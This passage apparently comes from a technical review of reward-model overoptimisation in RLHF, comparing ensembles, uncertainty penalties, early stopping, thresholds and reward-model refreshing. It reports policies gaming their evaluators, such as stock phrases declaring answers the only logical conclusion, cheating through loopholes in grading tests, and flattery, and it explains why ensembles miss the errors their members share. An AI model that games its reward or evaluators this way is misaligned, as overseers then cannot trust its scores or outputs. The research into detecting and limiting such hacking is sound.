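Eisenstein and colleagues then tracked this disagreement during reinforcement learning on the Reddit task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each validation post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, and fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. They conclude that a policy becomes highly tuned to the particular reward model that trained it.

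We can explain this by splitting each reward model's score into a part that all the models share and an independent, equally variable part that comes from the model's own random seed. Selecting for one model's score raises the shared part by only half as much as the score itself, as in the earlier example of a gold score with added noise. The score from another reward model trained on the same data would therefore rise by only half as much, because the other half of the gain is specific to the first model.

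Falling agreement is not conclusive by itself, because agreement could also fall if training moved the policy to unfamiliar responses, where every reward model is erratic, or if the five summaries became so alike that tiny differences decided their order. The best-of-n results are harder to explain in these ways. The reward model that made the selection rated its choices highest, models with the same pretraining seed rated them lower, and models with different pretraining seeds rated them lower still. One would expect this pattern if selection favours the selecting model's own errors. A policy trained on those scores would learn those errors too.

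Different pretraining seeds also made better ensembles. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds beat the untuned policy 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in its fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The two 2023 studies disagree about the best rule. Coste and colleagues favour the conservative ones, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did about as well as any other rule and that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The size of the members' individual errors probably explains some of this disagreement, because a conservative rule has less to correct when those errors are small. Coste and colleagues used tiny reward models and corrupted a quarter of the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that conservative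 rules slightly outperformed the others with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles with different pretraining seeds kept some faults. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the posts. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer specific claims leaves less room for error.

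The explanation Eisenstein and colleagues suggest is that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it for cases far from the training data. A policy can shift toward responses on which every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The members then agree, so the disagreement penalty is close to zero even though their reward estimates are wrong.

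The mathematics is simple. Suppose member i's error is c + uᵢ, where c is common to all k members and the uᵢ are independent of c and of each other, with equal variance. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k},\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

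The common error c doesn't affect the disagreement. If both variances are 1, five members have an average disagreement of 0.8, and making the common error ten times as large wouldn't change that.

More members don't help much either. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors are normally distributed, the ensemble's mean score overrates the best-scoring of K candidates by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. If the error the members share and each member's independent error both have variance 1, and K = 32, the bound is 3.7 points for one reward model, 2.9 for five, 2.65 for a hundred and 2.63 for an infinite ensemble.

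Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores can detect an error that all the members share. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Five scores of 5 are equally consistent with a superb response that the members judge correctly and with response D. A developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell the two apart.

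In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four evaluators was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Under the equal-variance formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between the members' errors, and at that correlation even an infinite panel would be equivalent to only 1.8. The 1.5 estimate is probably somewhat too low, because they measured the errors against another learned evaluator, and any mistake that evaluator makes looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

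They also compared six ways of using five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. No rule chose clearly better answers than the plain mean. Using several evaluators instead of one reduced overrating and slightly improved the quality of the chosen answers. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so there was little room for the rules to differ.

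A more optimistic theorem assumes that the reward models in an ensemble are right on average about every response, which means that c is zero. Under that assumption, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that training on the mean of n reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models would halve it. The paper leaves shared bias to future work.

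In one experiment, combining evaluators from different companies did not stop a policy from exploiting errors they shared. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics and rewarded it when evaluators judged its answer correct. With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose above 90% and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. The model had learned to write stock phrases declaring its answer the only logical conclusion. They then added frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models as evaluators. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found templates that most evaluators rated as correct.

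The reward in this experiment was the average of the evaluators' log-probabilities for "yes", so a single low probability reduced it sharply. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. One evaluator could therefore nearly veto an output, yet the policy still got past the panel. These evaluators were general language models answering a question, so the result may not apply exactly to reward models trained on preferences.

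Outside evidence did help. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the training prompts, the collapse largely disappeared. True answers are easy to supply in mathematics, but for the tone of a condolence letter they would have to come from more human judgements, which might contain the same biases as the original ones.

### Do uncertainty penalties reduce exploration?

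An ensemble of full-sized reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers later looked for ways to estimate uncertainty with less. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built five reward models from one language model by giving each a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. Small adapters on a shared network tend to behave alike, so they added a term to the training loss to make the adapters differ more. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the five scores from the reward.

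On Reddit summaries, optimising against the ensemble's mean reward alone led to clear overoptimisation. Adding an uncertainty penalty eliminated the overoptimisation and improved the gold score, but lowered the proxy score. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty may restrict exploration of unfamiliar responses, good or bad, and they list excessive caution about good responses as a limitation.

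Of the work on ensembles and uncertainty penalties, Zhai and colleagues' study comes closest to evidence about coverage. The ensemble members' disagreement about the policy's responses stayed within a moderate range during training, so the penalised policy must have produced fewer responses on which they disagreed. But the study offers the effect on exploration only as a possible explanation for the lower proxy score, and it didn't count the kinds of response that the reward model scored. Low disagreement can also mean that the policy has moved so far from the data that the members all make similar errors.

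A penalty based on distance from the data should be less vulnerable to this problem. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Let e be the vector of activations in its last layer for a given response. Their uncertainty estimate is

$$U=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{j} e_je_j^\top,$$

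where the sum covers every response in the preference data, b is a constant, and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible. Suppose λ = 1 and each eⱼ has length 1. If 9,999 training responses point in exactly the same direction as e, then U = 0.01b. If none has any component in that direction, U = b, a hundred times as much. So U is close to a direct measure of how thin the preference data were. The theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network, but in a test with known true rewards the estimate did track the reward model's error.

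Zhang and colleagues also change how the penalty works by looking for the one set of last-layer weights, within the plausible range, that is worst for the policy as a whole. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Penalizing each response separately amounts to assuming that the reward model is wrong in the worst possible way about every response at once, even if no single error in its last layer could produce all of those mistakes. The less pessimistic penalty presumably leaves the policy freer to try unfamiliar responses.

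More recent methods differ mainly in where they apply caution. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) has the reward model output a distribution instead of a number, with the stated aim of discouraging the policy from exploring where the reward model isn't confident. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features are unlike those of the reference policy's responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises atypical responses in best-of-n. The reward model has already scored all n responses, so the penalty can change only which one the system keeps and can't reduce coverage.

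*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and weights GRPO's updates by how reliable each score seems. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give lower scores to responses that a policy finds by searching for high scores. One question in the paper is whether a policy could then safely maximise the score with no other restraint. If developers dropped the KL penalty for this reason, they would also lose the ceiling it puts on rare responses.

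It is unclear whether any of these uncertainty estimates is very good. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared the common methods and found that the choice of method mattered less than the reward model's size and the model it was trained from. Most earlier studies started from general language models, and would probably have got better estimates by starting from models already trained to predict preferences.

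Even perfect uncertainty estimates would not let the penalty prevent the first probe of an unfamiliar kind of response, because the uncertainty can be estimated only after the policy has produced the response. The penalty then makes similar responses less likely. It should therefore reduce how often the reward model scores unfamiliar responses, but have less effect on how many kinds of them get scored at least once. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

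Changing both minus signs in Hahami and colleagues' formula to plus signs turns the penalty for disagreement into a bonus, which can lead a policy toward responses that the ensemble members score differently. Response A's score at β = 1 then rises from 1.22 to 3.46. Developers who want new preference data may want this, since responses the members disagree on are natural candidates for new labels.

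### What the combined score gives away

In ordinary training, the policy's updates depend on one number per response, and the policy cannot query the ensemble members separately. This doesn't lower the limit on how many bits the scores can carry, but it changes what information they carry.

Under the minimum or the variance penalty, a response loses reward when the ensemble's members disagree, and members tend to disagree where they had few examples to learn from. Low scores therefore carry some information about where the preference data were thin. This is an inference, and none of these studies tested whether a policy learns this information.

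A policy would find this signal hard to use. Response A's score of 0.52 is the same as that of a dull response that all five members rate at 0.52. To tell them apart, the policy would need its own estimate of each response's quality, so that it could treat a surprisingly low score as a sign of disagreement. A capable pretrained model may well have such an estimate, but the scores only affect its parameters, so it would more likely learn to avoid that sort of response. The signal is also noisy. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual error.

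An outsider could learn more if a developer trained one policy on the mean score and another on the variance-penalised score, with the same members, β and reference policy. If both policies were optimal, their log-ratios to the reference policy would give the two combined scores, each up to a constant for the prompt. Subtracting the penalised score from the mean would leave λ times the variance, again up to a constant. Anyone with both sets of weights could then rank the responses to a prompt by how much the members disagreed about them, without access to any member. Real policies don't reach the optimum, so the ranking would be rough. The five members' individual scores would stay hidden, because one mean and one variance can't determine five numbers.

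*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where an ensemble disagrees and also where human annotators disagreed widely. Its experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots. If the method were applied to a language model, it would give some responses low scores because the trainers were divided about them, and a policy that learned to avoid those responses would contain a rough record of what its trainers disagreed about.

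Merging the members into one network removes the disagreement signal, because the merged network produces a single score and a low score can't show that the members disagreed. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train a reward model with several sets of internal weights, called experts, and then average them into one ordinary network. They tried three versions, which differed in how many of the specialised experts were active for each token during training. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the versions with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. The gold score still fell somewhat after its peak.

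Ensembles mostly hide errors that have nothing to do with the raters. When the members differ only in their random seeds, combining their scores filters out the effects of the seeds. The raters' consistent preferences are in every member, so they remain, and a policy trained on the ensemble gets a clearer signal about them than it would from any one member. If the shared and individual parts of the scores have equal variance, a single reward model's score has a correlation of 0.71 with the shared part, while the mean of five has a correlation of 0.91.

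Some of what the reward models share does not come from the raters. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both. But lists were equally common in the responses people preferred and the ones they rejected. A policy that learns to write lists has learned about a bias in its reward models, which may come from the text they were all pretrained on, but very little about what its raters like.

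An ensemble could hide more about individual trainers if each member learned from a different group of trainers. A taste peculiar to one group would then raise only one member's score, and taking the minimum score would filter it out. But a group's peculiar dislikes would still affect the reward, because a single low score is enough to lower the minimum.

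## What do early stopping and hard constraints keep a policy from exploring?

Early stopping directly limits how much a policy can probe the reward model, because scoring ends with the run. If each update scores 1,000 responses, stopping a 1,000-update run at update 300 cuts the total from a million responses to 300,000. At 8 bits per score, the maximum information in the scores falls from 8 million bits to 2.4 million. That is still 24 times what 100,000 binary labels can hold, so having fewer scores gives very little protection by itself.

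Early stopping also limits how much training changes the policy, which probably matters more. Some kinds of answer become likely only after training has changed the policy in other ways. Suppose one kind starts with a probability of one in a billion and becomes ten times as likely every 100 updates as the policy drifts. The expected number of these answers that the reward model has scored is 0.04 by update 300, about four by update 500 and 43 by update 600. Stopping at update 300 will probably leave this kind of answer unexplored. It won't prevent the policy from exploring answers that the reference policy already gives often, because the reward model scores those in the first few batches.

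### Choosing when to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of updates, but the right number is hard to know in advance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small Qwen models solved programming problems and could cheat through loopholes in the grading. They defined the onset of cheating as the first update at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and also between repeats of the same run. When they used five repeats to predict the median onset of five others, the average error was 23.5%. Models that cheated more before training didn't always reach onset sooner. A better ordering of the same problems let training continue 96.6% longer without widespread cheating.

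Sampling more answers per problem brought the onset forward, as expected, since a policy that samples more per update should find a loophole in fewer updates. The number of updates is therefore a poor measure of coverage: 300 updates with 64 answers per problem produce four times as many scored answers as 300 updates with 16. However, these rewards came from automated tests, and a learned reward model's flaws may produce a less abrupt onset.

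A KL threshold adapts to the run and needs no new labels. But a threshold chosen for one method doesn't carry over to another, as Gao and colleagues showed for reinforcement learning and best-of-n. A KL threshold can also miss rare probes, such as the 1% probe described earlier.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses the measure behind its penalty to count unusual responses. It flags a response as an outlier if a difference this large from the reference policy's responses would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A rising share of outliers is a warning to stop training. If the reward model represents the 1% probes as unusual, they would roughly double the share of flagged responses, from 1% to 2%, so this signal should detect them better than average KL divergence does. This is an inference from how the signal works, and it would fail for a strange response that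 the reward model represents as ordinary.

A held-out evaluation can show whether the answers are getting worse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared stopping rules on simulated training curves in *EvalStop*. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while the other runs kept improving. Stopping after two consecutive drops in the evaluation score caught 99% of the declining runs and halted 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping at a fixed point caught every declining run but also halted 64.5% of the improving ones. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the declining runs. Real evaluation scores may be much less orderly than these curves, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages.

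Waiting for two drops increases coverage. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the second drop comes at least 15% of the run after the peak, and the reward model keeps scoring responses until then. Zhang and colleagues restore the best earlier checkpoint, which has learned nothing from those later scores. Restoring a checkpoint can therefore remove information from the policy, but the later responses still count toward coverage.

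If the held-out evaluation is another reward model trained on the same preferences, it may share the errors that the policy is exploiting, so its score may keep rising. Human ratings avoid this problem. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) says it is simple but expensive to collect fresh ratings throughout training and stop when they fall. If the ratings serve only to pick a checkpoint, they reveal very little about the raters to the policy, because a choice among 20 checkpoints carries at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

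### Stopping before the true reward can fall

An evaluation detects a decline only after it has begun. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule that stops before a decline becomes possible. They study an agent with a finite number of states and actions, and describe its policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

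γ is again the discount factor. The policy's expected total reward, J, is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, with a non-random policy at each corner. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy lies farthest in that direction.

For a single prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same response. Suppose the proxy scores for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and the true scores are 0, 2 and 1. Subtracting the average from each set gives a proxy direction of (−1, 0, 1) and a true direction of (−1, 1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 1/2, so the angle is 60 degrees.

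If training starts at the centre of the triangle and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest, it takes this path:

| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B and C | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| A reaches zero | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |

At first, training moves probability from A to C. Once A reaches zero, the path hits an edge of the triangle and has to turn. The only way left to raise the proxy score is to move probability from B to C, which lowers the true score. In general, an angle below 90 degrees guarantees that the true reward rises until the path first meets a boundary. Each later turn may cause the true reward to fall.

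To use the rule, a developer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training stops at policy πᵢ if the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}\;<\;\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, and the last factor is the length of the proxy direction, √2 in the example. When the gain is small, the step points well away from the proxy direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the inequality holds exactly when the step would lower the reward under some reward function within θ of the proxy. With θ = 60 degrees, the right side is 1.22. The path gains 1.41 per unit before the turn and 0.71 after it, so training stops at the turn, where the true score peaks.

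The rule has to be safe for every reward function within the bound. If the proxy in this example were perfect but the developer still allowed for an error of 60 degrees, training would stop at the same point, before the rise from 1.67 to 2.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems, using random reward functions and proxies at various distances from them. Across 30,400 data points, optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented this drop every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the random problems the mean loss was about 10% but the median was close to 0.1%, while in grids with a cliff both were above 40%. These figures exclude 320 cases in which the stopping algorithm was numerically unstable.

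### From small grids to language models

These experiments are good evidence that the geometry explains overoptimisation in small problems, but they provide almost no evidence about probing. They used value iteration, which reads the complete table of rewards without sampling responses, so the optimiser had access to every reward before the stopping rule took effect. A sampled version of the triangle run would start with each response at a probability of one third, so the reward model would score all three almost immediately. Stopping at the turn would then protect the true score without leaving any response unexplored.

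A developer would also struggle to apply the rule to a language model, because it requires the distance between two policies' frequencies over every possible continuation of a text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from samples, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. They think expert judgement or the amount of training data could provide a bound on the angle. A bound that is too high makes training stop too soon, while one that is too low removes the guarantee, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would without the rule.

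The first stretch of the path may also offer little reassurance. A language model gives most responses a tiny probability, so its starting policy is already very close to many of the polytope's boundaries. A path like the one in the triangle would hit a boundary almost at once. Actual training changes a rare response's probability roughly in proportion to that probability, so the probability approaches zero without reaching it, and the policy follows a different path. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent, but their experiments can't show whether that holds for language models.

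The reason for the turn does carry over. A policy can improve in ways that raise both rewards until those improvements run out, and after that, the proxy score rises only through changes that don't raise the true reward. Stopping at that point would keep the policy from learning many of the reward model's errors, even if the reward model had already scored responses affected by them.

### Holding the score at a threshold

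If the reward combines several scores, a single stopping time may be too late for one and too early for another. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore look for the value at which each score stops being useful, which they call its proxy point, and train the policy to reach that value and stay there.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the reply's wording matched that of the real reply. The other was 1 if a classifier found that the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. A separate evaluation score, which averaged several measures of wording and diversity, stood in for the ground truth. They chose it because it showed overoptimisation, not to model human preferences.

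To find the proxy points, they trained policies on each score alone, with no KL penalty, and recorded when the evaluation score began to fall. Because the two scores are correlated, they then fitted a surface to the results and found the best combination, which was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These joint thresholds worked better than the ones found for each score separately.

The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each average score to equal its threshold cᵢ. It does this with Lagrange multipliers μᵢ, which are weights that training adjusts as it goes:

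$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\mu)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_i \mu_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]-c_i\big).$$

If the average intent score is 0.44, below its threshold of 0.48, its multiplier rises and the policy gets more reward for matching intent. If the average is 0.52, the multiplier falls and can become negative, in which case training pushes the score back down. Another version treats the threshold only as a minimum, so once the score is above it, the multiplier falls towards zero and training mostly stops rewarding further increases.

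Both versions had higher final evaluation scores than ordinary PPO, and the one that held the scores at their thresholds did slightly better than the other. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse. The constrained policy also stayed more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. A version that maximised the scores below a cap did less well, probably because its training was unstable. In another experiment, a search algorithm adjusted the thresholds during a single run, which saved a lot of computation but still needed regular access to the evaluation score.

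A hard constraint's threshold applies only to the policy's average score, so individual replies can still score higher. The intent score of a single reply is either 0 or 1, so a policy with an average of 0.48 gets the highest possible score on 48% of its replies. The constraint limits how often the policy earns high scores but doesn't stop it from learning what earns them. Training also continues after the policy reaches the threshold, and the reward models keep scoring its responses.

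Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried the same approach with a larger policy and a learned reward model. The proxy score stayed near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing and the length of the answers varied unpredictably. The triangle shows how a policy can keep a constant proxy score while its answers change completely. A policy that always answers B and one that answers A half the time and C half the time both have an average proxy score of 1, but their true scores are 2 and 0.5 respectively.

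### What the threshold leaves in the policy

The threshold still determines which policy comes out of training, and this has a consequence for recoverability that the experiments didn't examine. Of all the policies whose average scores equal the thresholds, the one with the lowest KL divergence has the form

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_i \mu_i r_i(y)}}{Z}.$$

With one reward model, this is the KL-penalised optimum with μ in place of 1/β. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, a threshold of 1.35 gives the same policy as β = 1, and a threshold of 0.83 gives the same policy as β = 5. The scores are therefore as recoverable as under a KL penalty with an unknown β. With several reward models, only the weighted sum of their scores is recoverable. This is an inference from the objective and assumes that training reaches the optimum.

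The threshold may itself be informative. A developer who sets it where human ratings begin to fall has used information that was never in the reward. An outsider with both the policy and the reward model could work out the threshold from the average score of the policy's responses, and learn roughly where the developer stopped trusting the reward model. That isn't much information, since if there are 100 distinguishable settings, the choice of one carries at most 6.6 bits.

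### Keeping to familiar responses

Dai and colleagues propose behaviour-supported policy optimisation, which constrains the responses themselves. Their reward model keeps the part of the original language model that predicts the next token, and they train it to predict both people's choices and the text of the responses in the preference data. A token counts as unsupported if the reward model gives it a probability below one in 10,000.

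PPO uses a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from each point in a response. When the policy produces an unsupported token, the method replaces that estimate with a value lower than any real one (−15 in the main experiments), so the policy learns to avoid the token. Supported tokens keep their usual values, whereas a KL penalty or a cautious ensemble can also lower the reward for good, familiar answers. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method keeps improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

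They first checked whether the reward model is less reliable on responses with unsupported tokens. They collected responses from an ordinary PPO run, paired them with the initial model's responses, and compared the reward model's preferences with those of a larger gold model. The two models agreed 75.9% of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens and 58.1% of the time when they didn't. Two repeats gave smaller but clear gaps. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on, so the policy was producing more of the responses on which its reward model was only a little better than chance.

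In the main experiments, the policy was Alpaca-7B, and the reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled the reward models' training data. With the new method, the gold score rose throughout training for all three reward models, and the number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low. Most of the alternatives, including ensembles, showed overoptimisation. Under the older methods, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply when overoptimisation began.

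That count is more direct evidence about coverage than anything in the studies of KL penalties or ensembles. It shows that a constraint can reduce how often a reward model scores unfamiliar text during training, but not that the policy explored less overall. The gold score kept improving at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty could safely allow, and Dai and colleagues regard wider exploration of the familiar region as an advantage of the method. The reward model predicts raters' preferences most accurately in that region, so a policy trained this way may learn fewer of the reward model's errors and more of what the raters like.

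Another test used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a human. After 158 steps, the new method's answers beat the initial model's answers 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for an ensemble that took the minimum score and 46.8% for ordinary PPO. PPO had reached 50.8% at step 79. Stopping it there would have avoided the decline but gained almost nothing over the initial model.

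The constraint applies to each token separately, so it can let rare probes through. Three tokens that each had a probability of one in 1,000 can all pass the test, although their combination had a probability of one in a billion. Ordinary words in an unusual order can therefore still reach the reward model. Like an uncertainty penalty, the constraint can't prevent the first probe of an unfamiliar kind. An unfamiliar prompt may also have no familiar responses at all, a problem Dai and colleagues leave to later work.

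The policy may also retain a rough record of the preference data. If training suppressed certain tokens, someone comparing the policy with its reference model could guess that the data lacked them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be hard to tell these tokens apart from ones the policy avoids because they earned low scores.

### Which errors stay hidden?

Suppose a reward model overrates three things. It likes flattery, which is common in the preference data. It likes invented citations, which the policy starts to produce only late in training. It also likes strings of rare tokens that the preference data never contain. The methods would probably affect the policy's exploration of these errors as follows:

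| Error | Early stopping | Score threshold | Behaviour-supported optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Explored early | Explored, but used less | Explored freely |
| Invented citations | Probably unexplored | Explored if the policy drifts that far | Explored if the wording is ordinary |
| Strings of rare tokens | Unexplored unless they appear before the stop | Explored if they appear | Discouraged once they appear |

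None of the studies ran this comparison, so the entries are inferences from how each method works. Flattery is the hardest case because the reference policy already produces it and the reward model's training data contains plenty of it. It also reveals the most about the raters, if they rewarded it.

A threshold or a restriction to familiar responses also lowers the risk that a longer run will make the answers worse, so a developer has less reason to end the run. If a constrained run lasts three times as long with the same batch size, the reward model scores three times as many responses.

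## Does refreshing the reward model reset what the policy has learned?

Most of the defences covered so far leave the reward model unchanged during training. Refreshing replaces it with one retrained on people's comparisons of the current policy's responses. A policy then trains on the new scores and writes different responses, so the developer can run the cycle again.

Refreshing the reward model has two opposite effects on what a policy learns. If the policy has learned to exploit an error, people can see the exploit in the sampled responses and reject it. The new reward model then gives the exploit a low score, so what the policy learned about the old score is out of date. But training on the new scores also gives the policy more information about its trainers, because the new scores differ from the old ones partly as a result of what the trainers corrected.

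### What two rounds of scores reveal

Take the earlier prompt with responses A, B and C, reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and scores of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose C got its 2 through an error. The raters reject C, and the refreshed reward model scores the three responses 0, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the second round's optimal policy depends on which policy the KL penalty uses as its reference:

| Policy | A | B | C |
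|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After round one | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| After round two, restarted from the original reference | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| After round two, continued with the round-one policy as the new reference | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The continued policy still gives C about a third of the time, although C now scores no higher than A. Its probabilities depend on the sum of the old and new scores, so the old error still affects them, whereas a restarted policy's probabilities depend only on the new scores. A developer could also continue from the round-one policy but keep measuring the penalty from the original reference. This would produce the same policy as restarting, but only if training reached the exact optimum.

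A restart removes the old scores from the new policy, but an outsider who has both policies can still work out what changed. If both rounds used the same β and the same reference, dividing one optimal policy by the other cancels the reference:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)}=r_2(y)-r_1(y)+\text{constant}.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.61 for A, 0.61 for B and −1.39 for C, so C's score fell by 2 relative to the others, which is exactly the correction the trainers made. Real policies don't reach the optimum, so they would give a less precise estimate of the correction.

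Privacy researchers have found leaks of this kind in other models. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues, 2019) showed that comparing a language model before and after an update reveals a surprising amount of detail about how its training data changed. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports that, in several settings, access to both versions of a small classifier revealed more than access to the updated version alone. Neither paper studied reward models, but a developer who releases a policy after every refresh lets outsiders make the same kind of comparison.

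*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps a hand-written reward and adds a separate learned correction, g. The correction learns from people's comparisons between the current policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. Training keeps g near zero where the hand-written reward already ranked the behaviours as people did. Where it didn't, training pushes g towards lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour rather than raising that of the preferred one. So g is more or less a record of the behaviours that people rejected but the hand-written reward favoured. The method is for sequential decision problems rather than language models, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

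### Four rounds with simulated raters

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the most thorough test of repeated refreshing. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters learned from these choices. A policy then trained on the new reward model's scores for 6,000 steps of PPO. The researchers ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

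They tested three ways to train the reward model on the accumulated comparisons: using all of them, only the newest batch, or a fixed-size sample drawn from all batches. Using all of them worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence. Past about 200 nats, the gold score of the first-round policies fell below zero, while that of the fourth-round policies stayed positive with all three methods. However, using all the comparisons makes the reward model's training set grow with every round.

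They also tried carrying over the old reward models themselves, by averaging their scores, taking the minimum score or averaging their weights. With the smaller reward models, none of these did clearly better than using the newest one alone. With the larger ones, the mean and the minimum improved a lot and came close to pooling the data by round four. Averaging the scores has a drawback for exploration, though. In the three-response example, the mean of the old and new scores is 0, 1 and 1, so half of C's undeserved reward comes back, whereas taking the minimum removes all of it.

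The choice of starting policy mattered most for what a policy carried over from one round to the next. Each round could restart from the supervised fine-tuned model (the reference policy from before any RLHF), continue from the last round's final policy, or interpolate by averaging the weights of the last round's starting and final policies. Restarting was the most robust. Policies that continued from the last round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies with the same data sampling method improved every round. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly didn't recover.

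Refreshing the reward model clearly helped, narrowing the gap between proxy and gold scores from round to round. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

### What a restart discards

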